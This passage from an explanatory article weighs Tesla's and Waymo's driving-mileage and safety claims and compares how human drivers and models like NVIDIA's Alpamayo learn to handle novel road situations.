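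Musk literally said only that 10 billion miles were needed, so passing that total without success doesn't prove him wrong. It does show that the figure didn't predict when the system would be ready. The public total also counts miles driven with the software on, and Tesla may not train on those same miles. Waymo has over 200 million driverless miles, a small fraction of Tesla's FSD total, yet it was running a much larger driverless service. Waymo works in mapped areas and uses different sensors, so a mileage target for one company means little for another.

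Tesla's safety figures don't settle the matter either. Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* that the company's AI chief made this claim in July. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about one injury crash per 265,000 miles. At that rate, they would have a 24% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one.

Tesla also reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles under supervised FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Electrek notes that experts have long criticised the company's methods. Even a fair comparison would measure only how safely the software drives with a human supervising it.

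### What human drivers prove

People also learn to drive from finite experience, and every driver eventually meets something new. Koopman says they "muddle through". They do this partly by drawing on an understanding of the world that extends beyond what they have seen, and partly by being cautious, as Koopman was when he slowed down for the dog on its hind legs.

At least one kind of learner, the human brain, can learn to drive from finite experience, without an example of every condition. The fact that a dataset is finite therefore doesn't prove that machines will always drive worse than people.

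People don't obviously get more visual experience than machines do. Someone who is awake for 14 hours a day has about 82,000 waking hours by age 16. NVIDIA's collection has 80,000 hours of driving, from far more cities than most teenagers have visited. The teenager then needs perhaps 50 hours of driving practice, while Alpamayo was also pretrained on other data.

However, a child's experience is very different in kind from a driving model's. A child sees many of the same rooms, faces and streets every day, but can pick up a cup, turn it around, drop it, and ask an adult what it is for. The child sees the cup from many angles and learns what happens after each action. A driving model trained on recordings has only what the camera recorded and can't test other actions. Varied viewpoints also helped image networks recognise objects from unfamiliar angles, so some of the child's advantage may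 come from this variety.

Children also start with brains shaped by evolution, which a count of waking hours leaves out. Developers may need different model designs if inborn structure explains most of the human advantage, but practice in simulators could help if acting on the world matters more. Comparing hours can't show which explanation matters more, and human success doesn't show that current training methods can produce the same ability. The tests of Alpamayo 1.5 give reason to doubt that these methods have produced it yet.

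Human drivers are also a limited standard, and some of them passed the same stopped school bus that a Waymo car passed. Crash rates mostly reflect ordinary driving, so they don't measure how well people handle something new. A direct test would put people and driving systems in the same unfamiliar simulated scenes and compare how often each avoids harm. The LAION-C results on distorted photographs suggest that people don't have an advantage with every kind of novelty.
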